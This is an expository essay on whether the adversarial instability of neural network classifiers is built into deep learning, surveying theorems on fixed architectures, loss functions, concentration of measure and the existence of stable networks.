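# Is the instability of deep learning built into its method, and can known remedies remove it?

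## What instability means and how a network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and deep learning sets those parameters by fitting the function to examples. Networks built this way recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and write text. In many of them, a change to the input that is far too small to alter the right answer can still alter the network's answer. Mathematicians call this instability, while computer scientists more often call it non-robustness or vulnerability to adversarial attack.

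Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, published the best-known early case. They started from photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, labelled correctly. For each photograph $x$ they searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ give some other label $l$ of their own choosing:

$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^d .$$

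The changes they found had an average size of about 0.0065, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, and each altered photograph looked the same as the original. They picked the photographs in their published sample at random, and AlexNet labelled every altered version "ostrich".

Random noise harms accuracy far less than changes chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified half of them correctly. Chosen changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero. These changes also worked, in part, on other networks. The researchers scaled up the changes made for one network and tested the altered images on a second network, trained on a separate half of the data. The second network misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise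 of equal size.

Computer security researchers found the same weakness independently. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered malicious PDF files step by step until malware detectors classified them as harmless. The detectors included neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

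Instability has persisted despite more than a decade of attempts to fix it. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) attribute this to a "methodological barrier", meaning that something in the standard way of training networks rules out a cure. If that holds in general, more data and better tuning won't solve the problem and the method has to change, but if it holds only for special cases, a known remedy may be enough. Deciding which is true requires some knowledge of how networks are trained.

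### The training recipe

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) describes the standard method for training a network. It starts with $m$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where each $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and $y_i$ is the right answer for it.

Next comes the architecture: the number, width and type of the network's layers, which engineers normally fix before training. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\rho(t)=\max(t,0)$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers is then

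$$\Phi(x)=W_L\,\rho\big(W_{L-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_{L-1}\big)+b_L ,$$

and its parameters $\theta$ are all the entries of the $W$s and $b$s. For a two-way decision, the sign of $\Phi(x)$ gives the class. With more classes, the network outputs one score per class and the largest score wins.

A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ turns a wrong answer into a number. The usual one for classification, cross-entropy, charges $-\log v$ when the network gives probability $v$ to the right label, so a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training tries to make the average loss over the examples small:

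$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation. The sum contains the $m$ training points and nothing else.

Gradient descent is the algorithm used to minimise the average loss. Starting from random weights, it repeatedly computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-h\,\nabla\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\theta)$. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. Because the loss is not a convex function of the parameters, gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to find the best network available.

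Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples, so many different networks can fit the data exactly. The training algorithm tends to arrive at some of these networks rather than others, without any instruction to do so. This tendency is called its implicit bias.

Finally, engineers test the network on examples held back from training and measure how often it classifies them correctly. These examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a good score means the network performs well on typical inputs, but it can still fail on inputs very close to them. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs may be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie near virtually every test case, much as there is a rational number near every point on a line.

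### Measuring stability

Calling a change small requires a way to measure it. For a change $\delta$ with coordinates $\delta_i$, the three usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i| .$$

The perturbation set is the set of changes a model has to withstand, usually every change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$ for a stated norm and radius. A limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, for example, lets every pixel change by at most $\epsilon$. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a ball is a model of the attacker's power and a poor theory of what people see as similar. The changes available to an attacker may not form a ball at all. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker who disguises a PDF file can add content but cannot feasibly remove any.

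Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier $f$ gets right. Robust accuracy demands the right answer across the whole perturbation set. On $n$ test points:

$$\text{clean}=\frac1n\,\#\{i: f(x_i)=y_i\},\qquad \text{robust}=\frac1n\,\#\{i: f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for all}\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\}.$$

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ widely. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a conventionally trained network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 94.78%, but its robust accuracy was 0% when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of its range.

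Researchers cannot test every point in a perturbation set, so they usually run several strong attacks and count the inputs that survive them all. This count is an upper bound on the number of robust inputs, because a better attack may succeed on more of them. A certificate is stronger evidence because it proves that the answer on a given input cannot change anywhere in the perturbation set.

Two more quantities do much of the work in the theory. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes,

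$$r_f(x)=\inf\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\}.$$

The Lipschitz constant of $\Phi$ is the smallest $C$ for which $|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')|\le C\,\|x-x'\|$ for all $x$ and $x'$. It is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. For a two-way classifier, the size of the smallest change to $x$ that flips the answer, $r_f(x)$, satisfies $r_f(x)\ge|\Phi(x)|/C$, because the score $\Phi(x)$ must reach zero before the answer flips.

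In a deep network the magnification can compound from layer to layer. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on the magnification in each of AlexNet's eight weight layers, ranging from 2.75 to 11. Their product, nearly 800,000, is an upper bound for all eight layers together. A bound that large does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would have ruled them out.

The input margin is easy to confuse with the parameter-space margin, which describes how confidently a network fits its training data relative to the size of its weights. The two are effectively the same distance for a linear classifier, but they can differ in a deep network, so a theorem about one may not apply to the other.

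### A linear example

Instability does not need depth. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how it arises in the simplest classifier there is, one that computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ and reports its sign. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input moves the score by $w\cdot\eta$. If no coordinate may change by more than $e$, the most damaging choice pushes each coordinate by exactly $e$ in the direction of its weight's sign, or in the opposite direction to lower the score. The movement is then

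$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le e} w\cdot\eta \;=\; e\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i| \;=\; e\,\|w\|_1 .$$

With $n$ coordinates and weights of average magnitude $a$, that comes to $e\,a\,n$, which grows with the number of coordinates even though the change to each one stays just as small.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights average 0.01 in magnitude and each number changes by 1/255, one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, the score can move by 5.9 when every change pushes it the same way. In logistic regression, the standard way to turn such a score into a probability, that is enough to go from a 95% probability for one class to about 95% for the other. If the direction of each change were random instead, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.015 (for weights of roughly equal size), so random noise is a poor guide to the worst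 case.

But the original score is also a sum over all $n$ coordinates, and it could grow with dimension just as fast if its terms all had the same sign. Stability therefore depends on the ratio $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_1$, which is the input margin of a linear classifier in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

Classifiers trained on real data can be unstable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99%, although people can easily read such images. They then applied the same idea to deep networks. They treated the loss as if it were linear near the input and shifted every pixel by a fixed amount, in the direction given by the sign of the loss's gradient at that pixel. A shift of 0.007 per pixel, the size of one 8-bit step, changed the label that GoogLeNet,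 a deep image classifier, gave to a photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions. Their attack works, but this explanation of it is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how real networks behave along the line from an image to its attacked version. It found that the two lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more bends in the attack direction than in a random one. The linear example therefore proves that high dimension can be enough for instability, but not that this is what goes wrong inside a deep network.

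### Other uses of the word

Input instability, the kind described so far, can occur without an attacker. Blur and frost also change an image without changing what it shows. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a glass-like blur cut the ImageNet accuracy of one large vision model by 9.4%. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than a fall from 94.78% to zero. An adversarial perturbation is a change someone chooses to cause an error, and it is universal if the same change causes errors on many inputs.

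In retraining instability, the input stays fixed while the training varies. Retraining with another random seed, or on slightly different data, gives a model that answers some inputs differently. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports an experiment that trained a network twice under identical conditions, except that one starting weight was changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The second network came out substantially different from the first. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) studies the case where the training data vary from one model to the next. A related term, underspecification, means that the data and the test do not determine which of many models training should return.

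Engineers who train large language models also use "instability" to describe a training run that goes wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of language models with a 375-billion-parameter flagship, describes sudden jumps in the loss as a recurrent problem in such runs. Some runs never recover. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their random seed diverged. Rounding is one cause, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) traces how limited numerical precision can lead to training failure. A smooth run can still produce a network whose answers flip under tiny changes to the input. The argument over whether instability is built into deep learning is about this input instability, and from here on "instability" refers only to that.

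### Four meanings of "built in"

People who say that instability is built into deep learning may be making any of four claims, and each leaves a different way out.

One possibility is that the task itself causes the instability, because any accurate classifier for the data, whatever method produced it, has inputs close to ones it misclassifies. In weaker versions, a stable classifier exists, but the available sample is too small to identify it or no efficient algorithm can find it. Zhao distinguishes these geometric, statistical and computational difficulties, which have different remedies. More data could help with the statistical difficulty, and extra structure in the problem could help with the computational one. The only options for the geometric difficulty are to require stability against a smaller set of perturbations or to accept lower accuracy.

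Another claim is that the loss causes the instability. Empirical risk depends only on the network's values at the training points, so two networks that agree there have the same loss, however differently they behave a short distance away. Petersen and Zech give an example in which all the data lie on a single line, with one class on each side of zero. A linear classifier whose boundary crosses that line at zero gets every point right, even if the boundary runs almost along the line. If the boundary is tilted far enough, a point at distance 1 from the true boundary is only 0.01 from the learned one, so a tiny step off the line flips the answer. Biggio and colleagues had noticed the same freedom in malware detectors, where minimising risk hardly constrains the classifier in regions without data. If the loss is the cause, the remedy is a different objective, for instance one with a penalty on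 steepness, or adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst perturbed version of each example.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that, for certain problems, every network of a given fixed size that classifies accurately is unstable, whatever loss it minimises and however its weights were found. Stable and accurate networks exist for the same problems, but their dimensions have to vary with the data. If so, changing the loss alone would not remove the instability, and engineers would have to let the network's size depend on the data set instead of fixing it in advance.

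The last claim concerns the optimiser. The chosen architecture may allow stable networks that fit the training data just as well, while the implicit bias of gradient descent leads it to a fragile one. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, study this possibility in linear models, including models whose training objective already accounts for perturbations. They identify cases where gradient descent generalises poorly under perturbation although better solutions exist. Changing the algorithm can help in such cases, as can parameterising the same set of functions differently, because that changes which solution gradient descent reaches. Another option is to add an explicit penalty that favours stable solutions.

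If the loss does not distinguish stable from unstable networks, the optimiser determines which kind training produces, so the claim about the loss supports the claim about the optimiser. The optimiser claim requires that the architecture contain a stable network that gradient descent fails to find, so it and the architecture claim cannot both be true of the same problem. If the task itself makes every accurate classifier unstable, changing the loss, the architecture or the optimiser cannot remove the instability without reducing accuracy.

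## Theorems about a fixed architecture and a loss that sees only data points

The claim that instability comes from the architecture rests mainly on one theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. An early form appeared in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019), followed by a version with a full proof in 2021 and the journal version in 2025. The theorem covers ReLU networks of any width and depth with at least one hidden layer, applied to the simplest kind of classification, where a rule $f$ labels every point of $[0,1]^d$ as 0 or 1.

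### The theorem

An engineer draws $r$ training points and $s$ test points independently from a distribution $\mathcal D$. The hidden layers have widths $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$, and $P$ stands for the product $(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)$. Two more numbers set the strength of the conclusion: $p$ limits the probability that it fails, and $q$ is the number of data points near which the network must err. The theorem requires

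$$r+s\;\ge\; C\max\{p^{-3},\,(qP)^{3/2}\}$$

for a certain constant $C$. Then, with probability above $1-p$, all of the following hold:

- Some network of the chosen size reaches zero loss and labels every training and test point correctly.
- Every network of that size, including the accurate one, errs near at least $q$ of the points. A single change $\eta$, smaller than $\epsilon$ and affecting at most two coordinates, produces all $q$ errors, so the perturbation is universal.
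- A network of some other size gives the right answer everywhere within $\ell_\infty$ distance $(Cn)^{-4}$ of the data, where $n=\max(r,s)/p$.

The theorem fixes the rule $f$ first, then the perturbation size $\epsilon$, then the distribution, and only then the architecture, so the same distribution is bad for every architecture. This is stronger than the classical "no free lunch" theorem, in which the bad problem may depend on the learning algorithm. But the sample size comes last and must be large relative to the architecture, so for any given sample, the theorem does not cover networks that are big enough.

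### How the construction works

Bastounis and colleagues use a rule that depends only on the first coordinate. In one version, $f(x)=1$ when $\lceil 1/x_1\rceil$ is odd and 0 otherwise. This divides the square into vertical stripes with alternating labels. The label is 0 for $x_1$ between 1/2 and 1, 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on, with the stripes getting thinner towards $x_1=0$. Each stripe contains one possible data point, at $x_1=1/(k+\tfrac12)$ for stripe $k$.

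The second coordinate equals a tiny number $\delta$, smaller than $\epsilon$, at every point with label 1, and zero at every point with label 0. A network that computes $x_2/\delta$ is therefore right on all the data points, however many there are. Subtracting $\delta$ from the second coordinate makes this network answer 0 at every point with label 1, but the right answer stays the same because $f$ does not depend on $x_2$.

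The harder step is to show that no other network of the same size does better. With the second coordinate set to zero, all the data lie on a line, and the labels alternate from stripe to stripe. Along a line, each ReLU switches on or off at most once, so a layer of $N$ neurons divides the line into at most $N+1$ stretches, and the layer's output is a straight-line function of position on each one. Later layers divide these stretches further, so among $t$ consecutive points, at least $t/P$ lie on a stretch where the whole network's output is a single straight line. That line crosses the decision threshold at most once, but the labels change at every point, so the network gets nearly half of the points on that stretch wrong.

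The power 3/2 in the sample-size condition comes from the sampling. Draws land in thin stripes less often than in wide ones, and the probabilities fall off fast enough that $m$ draws reach only about $m^{2/3}$ different stripes. Finding more than $P$ alternations therefore takes more than about $P^{3/2}$ draws.

The stable network ignores the second coordinate. It builds a small plateau over each data point with label 1, using four neurons per plateau, so its width has to grow with the number of stripes the data reach.

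### What follows for remedies

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no regularised loss can help, because changing the loss only changes which network of the given size training returns. They conclude the same about adversarial training, which within a fixed architecture must reduce accuracy if it increases stability. More training data can make the instability worse. With the architecture fixed and a single test point, $r$ can grow without limit, and a network that fits the data then makes errors very close to examples it was trained on. They add that similar proofs work for the leaky ReLU, a common variant of the ReLU.

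They propose letting the dimensions vary with the data but give no procedure for choosing them, so the proposal is more a direction for research than a method. They leave open whether the stable networks solve some optimisation problem that an algorithm could handle, and another theorem in the same paper shows that the existence of such networks alone does not guarantee this. Engineers already match the size of a language model to the amount of data, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues point out in *The Price of Robustness* (2026), but the scaling laws behind that practice are about accuracy, and nobody designed them to produce stability.

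### How large the numbers are

The table evaluates the sample-size condition for networks of ordinary size, with hidden layers of width 1,000, and requires only one unstable point ($q=1$). Under the conditions in the proof, $C$ is about 4 million, and the table gives the results with and without it. The radius calculation uses the whole sample size as $n$. Splitting the data evenly between training and testing would multiply the radius by 16, and a smaller $p$ would reduce it.

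| Hidden layers | Examples needed, without $C$ | Examples needed, with $C$ | Stable radius, without $C$ | Stable radius, with $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.0\times10^{9}$ | $4\times10^{15}$ | $10^{-36}$ | about $10^{-89}$ |
| 10 | $1.0\times10^{45}$ | $4\times10^{51}$ | $10^{-180}$ | about $10^{-233}$ |

For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the network with two hidden layers has about 152 million parameters and the one with ten has about 160 million. Even ignoring the constant, the theorem requires more than six times as many examples as parameters for the shallower network, and more examples than anyone could ever collect for the deeper one. Overparameterised networks, by contrast, have fewer training examples than parameters.

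The true threshold may be lower than the proof's. The early form of the theorem needs only $3P$ training points, or about 3 million for two hidden layers, but it applies to a specially chosen training set rather than a random one. For ten hidden layers it still needs $3\times10^{30}$ points. The theorem implies nothing about stability below the threshold, so these figures rule it out as the explanation for instability in ordinary networks, without showing that those networks are stable.

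The radius is a more serious difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues use the third part of the theorem to argue that the task is not at fault, since a stable and accurate network exists. But a radius of $10^{-36}$ is far too small to matter. One brightness step in an ordinary image is about 0.004, and 64-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by less than about $10^{-16}$. A cleverer proof could not improve the radius by much, because the stripes themselves become that thin, and every accurate classifier has to change its answer where the right answer changes.

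Solving the condition for $q$ shows that the theorem can guarantee at most $((r+s)/C)^{2/3}/P$ bad points. A sample a thousand times larger therefore raises the guaranteed number a hundredfold but cuts their share of the data to a tenth. For the network with two hidden layers, "inaccurate or unstable" can mean one bad point in a billion.

I would not dismiss the construction, though, because the tell-tale coordinate does not depend on any of these numbers.

 

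### False structures

Thesing and colleagues had already based a general conjecture on the tell-tale coordinate. They call a rule a "false structure" if it agrees with the right rule on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. In their example, a person learns the foreign word for "fire truck" from pictures in which every fire truck comes with a small blue line. The person might conclude that the word means "blue line", and would then score perfectly on any test pictures with the same line. They conjecture that deep learning networks regularly learn false structures that correlate well with the right answer, are simpler to learn than the right rule, and are unstable.

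They tested the idea on a short version of the striped problem, with seven stripes and a tell-tale coordinate of size 0.0001. The networks had one hidden layer of 104 neurons, and Thesing and colleagues proved that this architecture contains a stable network with a loss as close to zero as anyone likes. They trained four networks:

| Training examples | Tell-tale coordinate present | What the network learned |
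|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | the tell-tale |
| 5,000 | yes | the tell-tale |
| 5,000 | no | neither rule |
| 10,000 | no | the stripes |

The architecture cannot be the cause here, because it could represent the stable solution. With the tell-tale present, both rules fit the data, and training arrived at the fragile one.

In another experiment, a network was trained to tell horizontal from vertical light stripes in images of 32 by 32 pixels. All 60 training images had an invisible brightness shift of 0.01, down for horizontal stripes and up for vertical ones. The network was right on 100% of test images with nearly the same shift and on 0% of images with the shift reversed. Thesing and colleagues suspected that it was adding up the pixel values, but it did not follow that rule exactly, since with shifts of 0.006 to 0.007 it scored 98.5% when the direction matched training and 0.6% when it was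 reversed.

The false structure in both experiments was planted on purpose. The experiments show that training can make a network rely on an invisible clue instead of an obvious one, but they cannot show that ordinary photographs contain such clues. Thesing and colleagues accept that mathematics alone cannot prove their conjecture, and compare it to a postulate in physics that gains support from experiments.

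### Stable and unstable networks side by side

Bastounis, Gorban, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, proved a theorem in which the stable and unstable networks have the same architecture. The data lie on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. Half of the probability is spread evenly over the $2^n$ corners of a cube that just fits inside the sphere, which have label 1. The other half falls on parts of the sphere well outside the cube, where the label is 0.

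One network outputs 1 exactly when a point is inside the cube or on its surface. It needs $2n$ hidden neurons, one for each face, and a threshold after them. It labels all the data correctly, but every data point with label 1 lies on the decision boundary. A small step from a corner stays inside the cube only if it goes inward in all $n$ coordinates. A random step does so with probability $2^{-n}$, so almost any tiny change flips the output.

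The stable network uses a larger cube, whose sides are longer by a factor of $1+\varepsilon/2$. It also labels all the data correctly, and the corners of the smaller cube now lie inside the larger one. With $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=8$, for example, the network withstands every change of length below 0.4, while the data points have length 1. The two networks have identical weights. Their biases, the constants added in each layer, differ by $\kappa\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$, where $\kappa$ is a scale factor that can be as small as one likes. So a stable and an unstable network can be arbitrarily close in parameter space, both with zero loss.

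The theorem also gives a lower bound on the number of unstable points. For $M$ training and test points in total, and any $q$ between 0 and 1/2 (now a fraction, not a count), at least $\lfloor(\tfrac12-q)M\rfloor$ points are unstable with probability at least $1-e^{-2q^2M}$. With $M=10{,}000$ and $q=0.02$, at least 4,800 points are unstable with probability at least $1-e^{-8}$, or about 99.97%. In 20 dimensions, a single random change then flips all 4,800 with probability at least $1-4800/2^{20}$, or about 99.5%.

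Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise does far less damage to real networks than deliberately chosen changes do, whereas in the cube example random noise of any size is nearly as damaging as an attack. The fragility of image classifiers therefore probably does not come from their training data lying exactly on the decision boundary.

The loss in this theorem is also coarser than the usual cross-entropy, because it compares only the final outputs, 0 or 1, and ignores the scores behind them. A point on the boundary has a score of zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, so minimizing cross-entropy would move the boundary away from the corners. The boundary need not move far, since a steep enough network can have a high score at a data point and a low score very close by.

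### Small weights and small Lipschitz constants

Keeping the weights or the Lipschitz constant small limits how steep the score can be, but Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues show that this is not enough by itself to make a classifier stable. Multiplying the score before the threshold by a small positive number $\beta$ shrinks its Lipschitz constant by the same factor but leaves its sign unchanged everywhere. The classifier therefore gives the same answers as before and is exactly as unstable. Von Berg and colleagues make the same point about classifiers that pick the largest of several scores.

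In the bound $r_f(x)\ge|\Phi(x)|/C$, where $C$ is again the Lipschitz constant, the guaranteed margin is the ratio of the score's size to the constant. A penalty on the weights alone does not guarantee a positive margin, because scaling the network down reduces the score and the constant together and leaves their ratio unchanged. At the corners of the cube, the ratio is zero at every scale. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) therefore derives its guarantee from both a limit on the Lipschitz constant and a gap between the highest score and the next. A training method that requires a score of at least 1 at each training point and also keeps the constant below $C$ guarantees an input margin of at least $1/C$ at those points.

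Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues are more hopeful about adversarial training, which they say can potentially address the problem. It checks the neighbourhood of each data point, so it can distinguish the two cubes. They caution, however, that in high dimensions there may be far too many nearby points to check.

They also warn that a stable network may fail on unseen data. They alter the distribution so that $k$ of the corners move onto the boundary of the larger cube. The previously stable network is then unstable at those corners, but a sample of $M$ points misses all of them with probability $(1-k/2^{n+1})^M$. From this they conclude that safe certification needs data sets exponentially large in $n$. That is true only if certification has to rule out exponentially rare failures. With $n=30$ and $k=1$, the bad corner comes up about once in two billion draws. More common failures follow the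 usual rule that $M$ tests without a failure can rule out failure rates well above $1/M$.

### Architecture or loss

The two theorems point to different causes because they concern different problems. The striped rule needs more and more linear pieces as data accumulate, and any fixed network can produce only a limited number. The cube needs $2n$ neurons however much data there is, so every architecture with that many neurons in its first layer contains a stable solution. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues therefore write that the architecture "isn't necessarily the source of the instability". They attribute the instability to a loss that depends only on the answers at the data points and so cannot distinguish between the two cubes.

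On the cube, a loss that checks nearby points would help, but a larger network would not, because the unstable solution exists at every larger size too. On the stripes, a better loss would not help once the stripes require more pieces than the network has. The conclusion that adversarial training cannot work therefore applies to the striped problem, not to deep learning in general.

### Class stability

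Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, approach the question from the other side and ask when stable networks exist. They begin by replacing the Lipschitz constant, which is infinite for any classifier that jumps from one label to another and so cannot distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. Their alternative, class stability, adds up the distance to the decision boundary over the whole input region $\mathcal M$:

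$$S(f)=\int_{\mathcal M} r_f(x)\,dx .$$

A single step at zero on the interval from $-1$ to 1 has class stability 1. A function that gives one label to rational numbers and the other to irrational ones has class stability 0. Because class stability is a total, it can hide fragile points. Moving the step from 0 to $-1/2$ raises the total to 5/4, although the points near the new step are no safer than those near the old one. The measure also weights all regions equally, whether or not data occur there, so von Berg and colleagues average over the data distribution instead.

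Liu and Hansen prove that on any bounded, closed region, and for any $\varepsilon>0$, some network agrees with the right rule at every point more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. They also prove that some network's class stability is nearly as high as the rule's. This does not contradict the striped theorem, whose data also lie in a bounded region, because Liu and Hansen fix $\varepsilon$ in advance and allow errors at points closer to the boundary than that.

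In the stripes example, fixing the perturbation size removes the need for dimensions that grow with the data. Suppose a network only has to withstand changes of up to 0.001. Data points can move that far without leaving their stripe only in the 21 widest stripes, ten of which have label 1. Ten plateaus of four neurons each can handle those ten, so a fixed network with 40 hidden neurons is correct and stable at every data point in the 21 stripes, about 77% of the data, however large the sample grows. At the remaining points, the correct label itself changes within 0.001, so no classifier could be both accurate and stable there.

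Liu and Hansen prove that stable networks exist, but they do not give a method for training them and leave open whether an algorithm can compute them. Their proof uses a network that approximates the distance to the decision boundary, a function with Lipschitz constant 1. They note that ordinary training does not usually produce such a network, because its loss compares the network's output with the labels and not with that distance. They also note that on unbounded regions the network may have to change its dimensions from one input to the next.

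### From constructed data to ordinary data

These theorems refute, by constructed example, the claim that low loss and high test accuracy guarantee stability whenever a stable network exists. The cube example does so without unrealistic sample sizes or radii. The theorems cannot show how often the failure occurs. Both papers describe their families of bad problems as uncountable, but in the striped theorem the rules differ only in one number between 1/2 and 1 and the distributions only in another between 1/4 and 3/4, so the problems are all stretched or shifted copies of the same picture.

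The architecture argument would apply to photographs only if their labels alternated at ever finer scales. Nothing suggests that they do. The altered images that fool classifiers look the same to people as the originals, so changes that small don't alter the correct label. The false-structure argument requires only some faint feature that happens to predict the label, and ordinary data could easily contain many. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues themselves call for "more appropriate models of reality" in place of theories that allow any distribution.

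## Theorems about the task, the sample and the limits of computation

The theorems about stripes and cubes concern neural networks, but other theorems cover every learner, or every learner of some broad kind. If one of these explained why image classifiers are unstable, the problem would not be specific to deep learning. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable. Three are the geometric, statistical and computational difficulties that Zhao distinguishes: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, or finding one takes too much computation. The fourth is that researchers have not yet found the right algorithm, and it is the only one of the four that would make the instability a fault of the method.

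### Concentration of measure

In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator. A point's height above the equator is one of its $n$ coordinates. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of these coordinates add to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. For $n=150{,}528$, the number of values in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical height is 0.0026. One hemisphere plus the points within 0.01 of it covers more than 99.9% of the surface.

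The same holds for regions of any shape because, of all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area when its border moves outward by a given distance. So if a classifier gives some label to at most half of the sphere, nearly every point with that label is close to a point with a different label. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube $[0,1]^n$, which contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They consider a class of images whose probability density never exceeds $U$, and a classifier that gives this class's label to at most half of the cube. For a random image from the class, the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer within $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

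$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, then $U=1$, and for $\epsilon=1$ the probability is 99.97%. A change of length 1 is tiny in the cube of photographs, where two random points are typically 158 apart. Spreading it evenly over all the values would alter each by 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step.

But an evenly spread class consists of pure static, with every pixel independent of its neighbours. If the class instead filled a cube with sides 0.5% shorter, $U$ would exceed $10^{327}$ and the formula would give no guarantee even at $\epsilon=10$. The pixels of real photographs are strongly correlated, which makes $U$ large.

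The choice of norm matters too. At the common $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for static. For example, if a classifier checks only whether one particular pixel value is above 1/2, changing that value by at most 0.5 flips its answer. That change is small in the $\ell_2$ norm, but an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 can flip the answer for only about 6% of random inputs.

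The theorem's definition of an adversarial example also doesn't require the right answer to stay the same, as instability does. The theorem covers every classifier, including the correct one, so under its assumptions the right answer itself changes within a short distance of nearly every input. Bastounis and colleagues object on similar grounds to a related theorem about all classifiers, arguing that we need to explain why networks fail where people do not.

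*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a second line of theorems that avoids this difficulty by counting a nearby input only if the classifier gets it wrong. Shafahi and colleagues' inequality for the cube implies that if the inputs are random noise and the classifier is wrong on 1% of them, at least 99.6% of inputs lie within distance 2 of an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only increases that distance to 3.

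Networks can have adversarial examples even when the task is easy. Bubeck and colleagues discuss an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which networks learned to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. The networks had adversarial examples near most points, although measuring a point's distance from the centre solves the task robustly.

### Whether ordinary data escape

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that robust classifiers generally require data that occupy very little space. Suppose a classifier fails on at most a share $\delta$ of inputs under changes of length up to $\epsilon$. Then at least one class has probability $1-\delta$ or more on a set of volume at most $Ce^{-n\epsilon}$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions and $C$ is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. The set is this small because only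 points at least $\epsilon$ inside the region are safe, and in high dimensions removing a layer of thickness $\epsilon$ removes almost all of the volume.

Small volume is not enough, since two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if each class lies mostly on its own set and rarely comes within $2\epsilon$ of the others. In their example on the sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a pole, with its distance from the pole uniformly distributed, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. The first class has infinite density at the pole, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing. A hyperplane separates the classes, and changes of size 0.01 can make it misclassify about a tenth of the polar class and, in high dimensions, almost none of the other.

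Because people recognise images reliably, Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably concentrated too. This is compatible with the earlier theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, who list extreme densities as a way to escape it.

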